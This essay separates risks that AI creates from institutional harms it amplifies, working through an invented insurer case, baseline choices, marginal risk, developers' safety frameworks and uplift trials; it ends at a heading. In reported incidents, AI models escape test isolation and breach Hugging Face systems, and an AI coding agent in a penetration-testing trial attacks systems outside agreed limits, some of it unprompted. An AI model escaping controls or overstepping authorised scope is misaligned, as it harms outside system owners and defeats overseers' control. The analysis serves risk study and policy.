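# How to tell risks that AI creates from institutional harms that it amplifies

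## What the question means and what depends on the answer

When an organisation uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system and people are harmed, the cause may be the system, the organisation, or how the two interact. Regulators, courts, journalists and safety researchers have to decide which. They often disagree, partly because they are answering different questions.

A hypothetical health insurer receives 100,000 requests a year for prior authorization, the approval a doctor must obtain before the insurer will pay for a treatment. A company rule tells clerks to refuse any request with an incomplete file, even where the patient's contract plainly covers the treatment. As a result, the clerks wrongly refuse 4,000 patients a year. They would refuse more, but on busy days they approve requests despite incomplete files. The insurer then buys a machine-learning model that drafts every decision,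 and keeps a few reviewers to sign off the refusals. Unlike the clerks, the model does not relax the rule on busy days. A year later, wrongful refusals have risen to 9,000 a year.

An auditor reviews the files and finds that clerks would have refused 4,000 of these patients anyway. Another 3,000 fall under the same rule, but busy clerks would have let them through. The last 2,000 had complete files, and all came from one hospital group. The model had learned in training a chance association between the layout of that group's forms and refusal, which no clerk or older checklist program would have followed. A reviewer with ten minutes per file would have caught 1,500 of these mistakes, but the insurer allows only one. The model gave reasons for the other 500 that were plausible enough to get past even a careful reviewer.

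### Three questions inside one

"Did AI cause this?" can be a question about where the mechanism starts. For 7,000 of the 9,000 refusals, it starts in the company's rule. It can also be a question about how much harm AI adds, which is 5,000 refusals, more than half the total. Or it can be a question about whether a particular change would prevent the harm, and the answer depends on the change.

| Change | Wrongful refusals prevented | Wrongful refusals left |
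|---|---|---|
| Repeal the rule on incomplete files | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Withdraw the model and bring back the clerks | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Retrain the model to remove the layout fault | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Give reviewers ten minutes a file | 1,500 | 7,500 |

The refusals prevented by removing each condition separately add up to 15,500, though there were only 9,000 refusals. This is because more than half of the refusals needed several conditions at once, and removing any one of those conditions would have prevented them. So two people who disagree about whether the rule or the model caused most of the refusals can both be right, and dividing the blame into shares that sum to 100% won't settle their disagreement.

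Three terms distinguish these answers. An *AI-specific risk* is one whose mechanism starts in the AI system and that people or older tools in its place could not reproduce. The layout fault is an example. An *amplified institutional harm* is one that an organisation's rules, incentives or staff already produced or would produce, and that AI makes larger, faster or cheaper. The 7,000 refusals under the rule are an example, and AI added 3,000 of them. A *joint harm* appears only when an institutional cause and an AI cause are both present, as with the 1,500 refusals that needed both a faulty model and a one-minute review. The 3,000 extra refusals under the rule also needed the model in a sense, but enough extra clerks would have produced them without it, which is not true of the 1,500.

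A *counterfactual* is what would have happened if one stated thing had been different, and each row of the table describes one. The *baseline* is the situation without the AI system, here the clerks and their 4,000 wrongful refusals. Last year's practice is only one of several baselines an investigator might choose. *Absolute risk* is the total risk from all sources, here 9,000 in 100,000, or 9%. *Marginal risk* is the risk with the AI system minus the risk under the baseline, here 9% minus 4%, or 5 percentage points.

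Much recent policy work uses that subtraction. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes risk models for cyberattacks and biological weapons that separate the harm expected without AI from the harm that AI adds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers centre their calculations on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. Subtracting the baseline is a sensible way to decide what to do about AI, but it leaves out the 4,000 patients in the baseline, so it is a poor way to decide what to do about the insurer.

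### The same mixture at real insurers

The insurer is invented, but its features are real. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large American health insurers in which 37% reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. It describes a process with a long record of delays and wrongful denials. In one study of Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans within the US public programme for older people, nearly 82% of appeals succeeded. That is a bad figure, even though it doesn't mean that 82% of all denials were wrong, since only a small fraction are appealed and those are presumably the stronger cases.

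The problems they list have different causes. Some insurers reportedly press reviewers to follow the software's recommendations in order to cut costs, a goal that predates the software. Some models lack facts that are missing from health records, or were trained on data from before a change in coverage policy. When a model writes the summary that a reviewer reads, the reviewer may open the file with an answer already in mind. This requires both a slanted summary and a workplace that relies on it.

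One of their examples is harder to classify. A model trained on an insurer's past denials will treat them as correct and repeat them. Mello said in KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that AI could "replicate a bad human system" because its data come from that system. If staff would have refused the same patients, the model is continuing an institutional harm. If the model extends the pattern to patients whom staff would have approved, the extra refusals need a separate explanation. Mello and her co-authors say there is still little concrete evidence of how well these tools work in insurance, so nobody can yet produce the table above for the industry.

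### Where people locate the main danger

Alex Hanna, a sociologist of AI data work at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, focus on the people who use AI to exercise power. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they cite wrongful arrests, wage theft through software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. In these cases, somebody decides to delegate authority to an automated system, and poor, Black and Indigenous families bear much of the harm. Hanna and Bender call the risk of human extinction imaginary. They also argue that social scientists can study present harms, whereas outsiders cannot check much of the research behind the extinction warnings because it comes from companies that will not disclose their training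 data. Bender still held this view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that such warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

This position has the advantage of needing no forecast. But it is a less complete account of where harms start, because some of the harms on Hanna and Bender's own list do not depend on anybody's policy. For instance, they complain that language models produce fluent text without citing real sources, and that readers mistake it for reliable information. That problem comes from how the models work, and it would affect a well-run charity as much as a ruthless insurer.

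A different group accepts that AI brings risks but doubts that most of them are new. In September 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was preparing a risk framework for AI. Grotto, Falco and Maifeld-Carucci, in *Response to “Request for Information”*, urged it to adopt a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks are extensions of the risks of other digital technology unless someone proves otherwise. They argued that where AI exposes a gap in existing rules, regulators should first try to fix those rules, for AI and other software alike, and write new ones only if that fails. They reasoned that AI will be part of ordinary software for the foreseeable future, and that a new technology does not necessarily bring new risks. In Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, gave the examples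 that bias was a risk in credit scoring long before lenders used AI and that the law already has ways to assign liability for automated systems. The later argument that AI is a "normal technology" is similar.

Machine-learning models do differ from ordinary software, according to the same discussion. Vendors of ordinary software can list a security flaw and issue a patch, but a model's weakness may lie in what it has learned, in which case there may be nothing discrete to patch.

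A presumption assigns the burden of proof, but it works only if somebody looks for evidence against it. In the case of the invented insurer, an auditor who followed the presumption would go straight to the rule on incomplete files, which accounts for 7,000 refusals. The auditor would identify the other 2,000 only by also sorting the refusals by hospital. AI companies have shown little interest in this kind of search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that, of the companies it reviewed, only Meta had committed to scanning for novel risks after releasing a model.

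Others hold that the most capable systems bring dangers no institution has produced before. Laws, audits and chains of command rest on the assumption that a tool does what somebody chose to do with it, which is false of a system that acts in a way nobody chose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers the risk of "loss of control", in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

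During internal security tests in 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company had reduced the safeguards for the tests, and adds that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. The mechanism looks specific to AI, because an older security scanner attacks the addresses its operator enters. But there was also an institutional lapse, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Such an alert might have shortened the breach without preventing it. In that case,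 the AI system started the harm, and the system and the lack of monitoring together caused some of its extent. Bender's suspicion that companies like to advertise their products as dangerous deserves some weight here, though admitting a failure to monitor the model would be an unusual way to advertise it.

The camps' concerns overlap more than their tone suggests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes an institutional cause, "competitive dynamics", which is the pressure on developers and states to release systems before they are safe. Respondents put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from it at 16.6% on average, with a 95% interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the risk lists of AI ethics and AI safety researchers. The safety list includes systems that cannot adapt to a changing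 environment, a problem an insurer faces whenever its coverage policy changes. The camps still disagree about how much of the serious harm to come will be harm that no institution chose or would have tolerated.

### What depends on the answer

The choice of remedy depends on the answer. Engineers can retrain a model, managers can change a rule or a staffing level, and legislators can forbid the rule outright. But a remedy that would work doesn't necessarily identify the cause. *Astra* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a risk framework for India, defines AI safety risks as hazards from design flaws that make a system depart from its intended function. It also offers laypeople a shortcut, which counts a risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. In the case of the invented insurer, the definition excludes the 7,000 refusals under the company rule because the model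 is doing what the insurer wants, but the shortcut includes them because a new version could simply approve incomplete files. The shortcut gives a useful list of things engineers can fix, but it would attribute a management decision to the software.

Liability also depends on the answer. If the rule caused a refusal, the patient's complaint is against the insurer. If the layout fault caused it, the firm that trained the model may also be liable, and the two companies will probably blame each other if the fault was missed in a one-minute review. Grotto and his co-authors noted that different parties may own the data and the algorithm, which complicates liability and insurance. KFF Health News reports that class actions in the United States already accuse insurers of using AI to withhold treatment wrongfully, an accusation that could apply to any of the auditor's files.

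The answer also affects which risks safety policies cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) closely tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm be "net new", meaning impossible with the tools of about 2021. This criterion covers more than AI-specific risks, because an outcome also counts as net new if the older tools could not have achieved it at that scale, by that actor or for that cost. A greatly amplified old harm can therefore qualify. The insurer's case is excluded by its severity, since the framework concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such criteria can bring whole subjects into a policy or leave them out. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the same revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical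 risk. The company's 2026 governance framework, written to satisfy Californian and European law, again includes "harmful manipulation" among its categories.

Those laws each limit the risks they cover. *California SB 53* (2025) excludes from "catastrophic risk" harm from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a large AI model. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. The EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice wrote on the same site that they expected its duties to bind only about 5 to 15 companies, so other rules have to deal with the insurer.

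### Two opposite errors

One error is to blame the software for a policy. If the insurer apologises for its algorithm, withdraws it and brings back the clerks but leaves the rule unchanged, 4,000 patients a year will still lose treatment. Managers have a reason to like blaming the software, because it attributes the harm to a malfunction rather than a decision.

The opposite error is to blame the policy for a fault in the software. A regulator strikes down the rule on incomplete files and closes the case, but the model keeps refusing 2,000 patients of one hospital group whose files were complete. The vendor then sells the model to a second insurer that never had such a rule.

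To avoid both, an investigator does best to work in a fixed order. She first chooses what to compare the AI system with, because every later number depends on it, and then measures how much harm the system adds to that baseline. Next she traces the causes of individual cases by removing one factor at a time, as the auditor did with the files. She then checks the incident records for the same fault at organisations with different rules, which would point towards the model. Finally, she tests the effect of speed by asking whether the harm would have been the same in kind but smaller if the system had worked at the clerks' pace and somebody had noticed after the first twenty refusals.

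## Choosing what to compare AI with

The auditor at the invented insurer compared the model with last year's clerks and found that it added 5,000 wrongful refusals. For other comparisons, suppose she runs the same 100,000 requests through the vendor's previous version, the most accurate product on the market and the product a rival insurer uses. She also works out what a clerk with no backlog would have done by following the company's rule exactly.

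| Baseline | Wrongful refusals | What the model adds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI: the clerks as they worked last year | 4,000 | 5,000 | What did bringing in AI do to patients? |
| A human doing the task: an unhurried clerk who follows the rule | 7,000 | 2,000 | Does the model make mistakes that a person with the same instructions would not? |
| The best AI already available | 7,200 | 1,800 | How much harm would a better product avoid? |
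| The developer's previous model | 8,400 | 600 | Is the update worse than the version it replaces? |
| A competitor's model | 9,300 | −300 | Is this insurer's product worse than its rival's? |

The model and its 9,000 refusals are the same in every row. The patients' lawyer would quote the first row and the insurer's lawyer would quote the last, and both figures would be correct.

The two rows about people differ because last year's clerks let incomplete files through on busy days, while the unhurried clerk refuses all 7,000 patients caught by the rule. Comparing the model with him therefore isolates the 2,000 refusals caused by the layout fault. This human baseline is useful for finding faults that start in the model, but it is a poor guide to what happened to patients because no such clerk ever worked there.

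"Best" also means something different in debates about weapons and cyberattacks. An insurer wants the product that makes the fewest mistakes, but a security analyst worries about whichever available model would help an attacker most. She needs to know whether an attacker who couldn't use the new model would get the same help elsewhere.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a similar range of baselines and says that the right one depends on the purpose. It also explains that companies like to report differences in risk because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to have good data on their absolute probability, but testers can often tell whether one model is more dangerous than another.

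An investigator should describe any baseline in enough detail for someone else to reconstruct it, including the year, the tools, the people and the time they had. A common error is to compare two situations that differ in more than the use of AI. If the insurer had dismissed half its reviewers in the week it installed the model, an investigator who compared counts from before and after would also attribute the effects of the dismissals to the model.

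### The six steps of the 2024 framework

Nuclear and transport regulators used marginal risk before AI companies did. In AI, the approach owes much to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who set out a framework for it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about whether developers should publish the weights of their models, the learned numbers that let anyone run a model on their own machines. Critics had listed the harmful things people could do with such models. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors wanted to know how much of this people could already do with closed models or a search engine. Their framework has six steps:

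1. Identify the threat: who would attack whom, and by what means.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning the harm this threat causes without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences against it.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily the defences could grow to meet the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 3 and 5 are easy to skip, but they can change the answer. For example, a gang might send a million fraudulent emails a month. If filters stop 99% of them, 10,000 arrive, and if 1% of the recipients pay, there are 100 victims. A language model then lets the gang send ten million. If the filters still stop 99%, there are 1,000 victims, so the model has added 900. If the email provider responds by blocking suspicious senders and stops 99.9%, there are still 100 victims, so the model has added none. A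 test of how well the model writes fraudulent emails would give the same result in both cases.

Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and concluded that the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. They also found that some of the disagreement arose because the studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions. Their assessment of the evidence dates from early 2024, so it cannot be relied on for the models of 2026, but the framework's steps still work and also suit harms inside organisations. At the insurer, the existing defences are the reviewers and the appeals process, and step 5 is to check whether a longer review would catch the new mistakes.

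### An amount or a kind

Williams and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean an amount of risk, which can be large or small. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture-capital firm that invests heavily in AI companies, has used the same phrase to mean a new class of risk, which a technology either brings or doesn't.

The investor's usage has a reasonable purpose. If AI only adds to a familiar risk, existing law may already deal with it, much as Grotto and his co-authors argued when they proposed their rebuttable presumption. The problem is switching between the two meanings within an argument. For example, a study might find that a model adds little to the harm from some threat, and a commentator might report that the marginal risk is low. A legislator who takes "marginal risk" to mean new kinds of risk could then conclude that AI has introduced nothing new, even though the study measured only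 the amount of added harm and provided no evidence about whether any of the risks were new.

Suppose the layout fault at the insurer had affected 20 patients a year instead of 2,000. Most auditors would ignore an effect of 0.02 percentage points, but it would still come from a fault that no clerk or checklist program could have produced. If the vendor sold the model to 100 similar insurers, the fault would affect 2,000 patients a year. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a large harm as a new kind of harm. The 3,000 extra refusals under the company's rule are a very old kind of harm, despite their number.

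An investigator compares rates of harm with and without the system to establish how much harm AI adds. Showing that AI creates a new kind of harm requires tracing how the harm came about and asking whether people or older tools could have produced it in the same way.

### OpenAI's "net new" test

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses both ideas, which are hard to separate. The company was still applying the framework in September 2026, and the threshold it quoted then matched the April 2025 version. In August, OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, so a revision is likely.

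For OpenAI to track a capability closely, the risk has to meet all five criteria:

- *Plausible*: somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm is large enough to meet the threshold that excluded the insurer's case.
- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at least not at that scale, by that actor or for that cost.
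- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

The net new criterion can cover amplified harms as well as new kinds of harm, because its wording includes scale, actor and cost. Severity aside, an attack that locks a hospital's computers for a week isn't net new, because criminals could already do this in 2021. But it may well be net new if someone describes it as an attack on 500 hospitals in one night, as the work of one teenager, or as something that costs $200, even though what happens inside any one hospital is the same as before. How large an amplification must be to count as new therefore depends on how specifically someone describes the outcome.

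Treating an increase in scale as a new risk is defensible when deciding where to put safeguards. When one hospital closes for a week, its neighbours can take its patients, but not if they all close on the same night. An increase in scale can therefore change how a harm affects people, but it does not show that the mechanism started in the AI system.

OpenAI also classifies the capabilities it tracks as *High* or *Critical*. A High capability significantly increases "existing risk vectors", or known routes to harm. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. The High category therefore covers risks that AI amplifies, even though OpenAI tracks only risks that it considers net new. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making known threats than they would get from unlimited use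 of the tools available in 2021.

The definition of Critical is also mixed, because it covers both new threats and the automated production of existing weapons. A model is Critical in biology if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making an already regulated agent without human intervention.

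On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also tested it on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing far less text.

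The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol shows a difference of degree, which OpenAI called a "significant increase". Skilled people were also finding unknown flaws in browsers long before 2021. Astra is Critical because, with the right tools and access, it can find such flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is a good reason to call the threat new, because older tools needed an expert to direct them. But showing that it is new requires a comparison with what people and tools could do before such models existed, not with the previous model.

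A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development as well as before release, so OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened those safeguards.

### A later date and a stricter test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a later baseline for one of its thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a model that could help a well-funded team produce novel chemical or biological weapons. With the model, the team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

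Anthropic's baseline includes any help that 2023 models gave, while OpenAI's 2021 baseline excludes it. This difference matters only to the extent that those models were useful to weapon-makers. Importantly, both baselines stay fixed as newer models come out. However, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no baseline year, so readers have to guess what to compare a model with when judging whether it would "significantly help" people.

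OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 combines a moving and a fixed baseline. It puts a model in the lowest tier for chemical and biological risk if the model offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines. That baseline changes over time because search engines now include AI-written answers. For the next tier, the framework compares the model with the tools available in 2021, which is a fixed baseline.

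Meta's test is much harder for a model to meet. In the framework it published in February 2025, Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is a but-for test applied in advance, and its baseline includes every other model.

Under this test, a dangerous model can stop counting as uniquely enabling once another company releases an equally dangerous one. Suppose that only model A can guide an amateur through an attack on a water system, so it meets the test. A month later another company releases model B, which can do the same. Removing either model alone would no longer prevent the attack, so neither meets the test, even though there are now two ways to carry out the attack. This is *overdetermination*, in which two or more causes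 are each enough to produce the harm, so removing one changes nothing. Both models would meet the test if it used a 2021 baseline. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies its test, so it may be less permissive in practice than its wording suggests.

### Five small increases

A baseline that includes other companies' models rises whenever one of those companies releases a more dangerous model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call this a "post-AI" baseline. It includes the most risk-enabling models already available, while a "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems and assumes, for instance, only the technology of 2023. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. They warn that under a post-AI baseline, each new model can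 look safe while the models' combined risk becomes unacceptable.

Suppose the risk of some kind of attack starts at 100, in arbitrary units, and a safety rule allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 25% over the models already available. Five releases follow, and each raises the risk by 20%.

| Release | Total risk | Rise over the last release | Rise over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
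| 1 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 144 | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 173 | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 207 | 20% | 107% |
| 5 | 249 | 20% | 149% |

Every release passes, and after five the total risk is 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49 times its starting level. After 13 it would be more than ten times the starting level, and the rule would still not have stopped any release. If the 25% limit were measured from a fixed baseline, the second release would fail. The five releases could come from five companies, each of which could truthfully say that it had released one model and raised the risk by a fifth. People might not notice the increases, because uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without an AI system, may be too small to detect a 20% step.

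The moving baseline is still useful. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to block the third release. The first two models are already available, so blocking the third would keep the risk at 144 instead of letting it rise to 173, preventing 29 units of risk. The fixed baseline gives a figure of 73, but 44 of those units would remain even if she blocked the release. She needs the moving baseline to make this decision and the fixed one to judge whether the total risk has become too high.

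A limit on total risk puts the last company to arrive at a disadvantage. If society will tolerate 150, the first two companies use up 44 of the 50 units available, and the third has to stop or pay for much stronger safeguards. It will complain, with some justification, that the others only got there first. Someone then has to make all three companies reduce their risk, which no company can do alone. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

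### Competitors as the baseline

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The evidence is stronger for some than for others. Anthropic wrote in its policy at the time that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that it might adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Amazon mentioned only "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", which refers to competitors' models only if "existing tools" include them.

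The clauses became broader within about two years. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It widened the clause in October 2024. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause, but OpenAI added one in April 2025. Before lowering its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit that it is making the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

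Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons. Anthropic argued that an unprotected model of its own would add little risk if another company's were already available. OpenAI argued that another company's unprotected model limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The regulator reasoned the same way about the third release, and the reasoning is sound if the companies are right about the facts. Williams and colleagues suspect another motive, which none of the frameworks mentions: safeguards take time and money, and a company may not want to be the only one spending them.

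Their main objection is that a company can rarely know the facts. It would have to establish what a rival's model can do, which is difficult even for its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company would also have to know which safeguards the rival uses, and the rival may keep some of them secret. A company under commercial pressure is likely to resolve such doubts in its own favour.

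Even if the company is right about its rival, the total risk from misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths that an attacker could combine.

The argument also fails for accidents, because one company's accidents add to its rival's rather than replacing them. Suppose a rival's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to 1 in 100,000 of its 10 million users, or 100 people. A company with 40 million users has safeguards that prevent almost all such advice. If it lowers them to the rival's level, about 400 more people receive dangerous advice. Similarly, if two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, together they pose roughly twice the danger of one.

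Williams and colleagues also worry that these clauses let the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival helps only a little, since OpenAI could keep it by being only slightly better than the worst company. They say an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

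Some courts have already rejected a similar defence. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that he would have fallen ill even if he had never worked there. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable.

### Reporting both figures

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The earlier version committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, though the competitor clause allowed an exception. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if others do not. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on,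 the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

In exchange, Anthropic promises more disclosure. Every three to six months, it is to publish a risk report that gives the absolute risk left from each threat after its safeguards. The policy requires the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks from other companies' models. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how far this influenced the decision, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the responsible scaling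 officer.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what you wanted from the policy. Someone reading such a report after the fifth release in the table would see both the 20% and the 149%, and could object. But the policy also allows Anthropic to go ahead when the total is high, and Anthropic decides whether the total is high enough to trigger the extra duties. The comparison with competitors can also make the policy stricter. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay its own models until it does.

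An auditor can report both figures without this analysis. For the insurer, she would write that the model wrongly refuses 9,000 patients a year, which is 5,000 more than the clerks did and 600 more than the previous version would have. If the vendor quotes only the 600 in its sales material, a buyer can look up the other figures in her report.

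## Measuring how much risk AI adds

The auditor could fill in her table because she had 100,000 files and could run them again under each baseline. No such files exist for a biological attack that hasn't happened, and hackers rarely publish their failed attempts. Researchers therefore estimate what AI adds to these risks in two main ways. In a controlled trial, they give an AI system to some people but not to others and compare how well the two groups do at a task. In a quantitative risk model, they break a harm into steps, estimate each step with and without AI, and combine the estimates. A trial gives fairly good evidence, but only on a narrow question. Regulators want to know how much more harm to expect, and a risk model estimates that, though with much weaker evidence.

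### How a trial measures uplift

To measure *uplift*, or how much AI improves what people can do, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. If people chose for themselves, the most skilled might choose AI, and the researchers would credit the AI with their skill. Random assignment spreads skill roughly evenly, though in a small trial one group can still get more skilled people by chance.

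The researchers also have to choose an outcome before they start, such as finishing a laboratory task by a deadline, and decide what the comparison group may use. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials, and found that practice varied widely. Some trials allowed the comparison group only a basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or other software. These rules are hard to enforce. One interviewee pointed out that people in an AI trial can easily cheat, whereas the control group in a drug trial probably can't get hold of the drug.

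### Two biology trials with different results

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but the researchers blocked AI and messaging on their laptops.

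Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, but this isn't evidence that AI has no effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters.

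Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. These results don't rule out a doubling of novices' success, though a tripling looks unlikely.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models of about the same age on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets of problems with expert scores, the novices with AI also beat experts who had worked without it. The design was weaker, because ten participants alternated between working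 with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned a condition for each task, and most of the other 47 did only one task. Those weaknesses probably can't explain a fourfold difference.

A more likely explanation is that a model can do most of a task itself when the task is answering questions on a screen. Models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. At a laboratory bench, a person has to do the work by hand, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It cites two older null results, from an OpenAI study of 100 people and a RAND exercise in planning attacks. The OpenAI study tested GPT-4, which is far too old to guide decisions about current models.

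### A cyber trial that also counted overreach

The newest trial studied penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a client's systems, with permission and within agreed limits, to find weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network. Experts then graded each security finding by severity.

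People with AI averaged 65.95 points and 15.3 valid findings, while people without it averaged 26.75 points and 5.6 valid findings. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI did better on both measures. If AI made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about four times in 10,000. But individual results varied widely, and the highest score came from someone working without AI.

Yu and colleagues also counted actions against systems outside the agreed limits. Of the 20 people with AI, 15 took at least one such action, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The group with AI took 505 such actions in total, 87% of them by four people, and the group without AI took 8.

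In real work, this kind of overreach could harm whoever owns the other systems, so it matters whether the person or the agent starts it. All the people with AI had told the agent what it could attack. When the researchers ran the agent without a person directing it, it still made 73 attempts outside the limits, which suggests that overreach can start in the AI system. That was only one run, though, and records of the trial show that people's instructions also influenced which targets the agent treated as permitted. The difference between 15 people and two shows that AI added overreach, but the records are needed to work out how it happened.

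### Why experts can gain when novices do not

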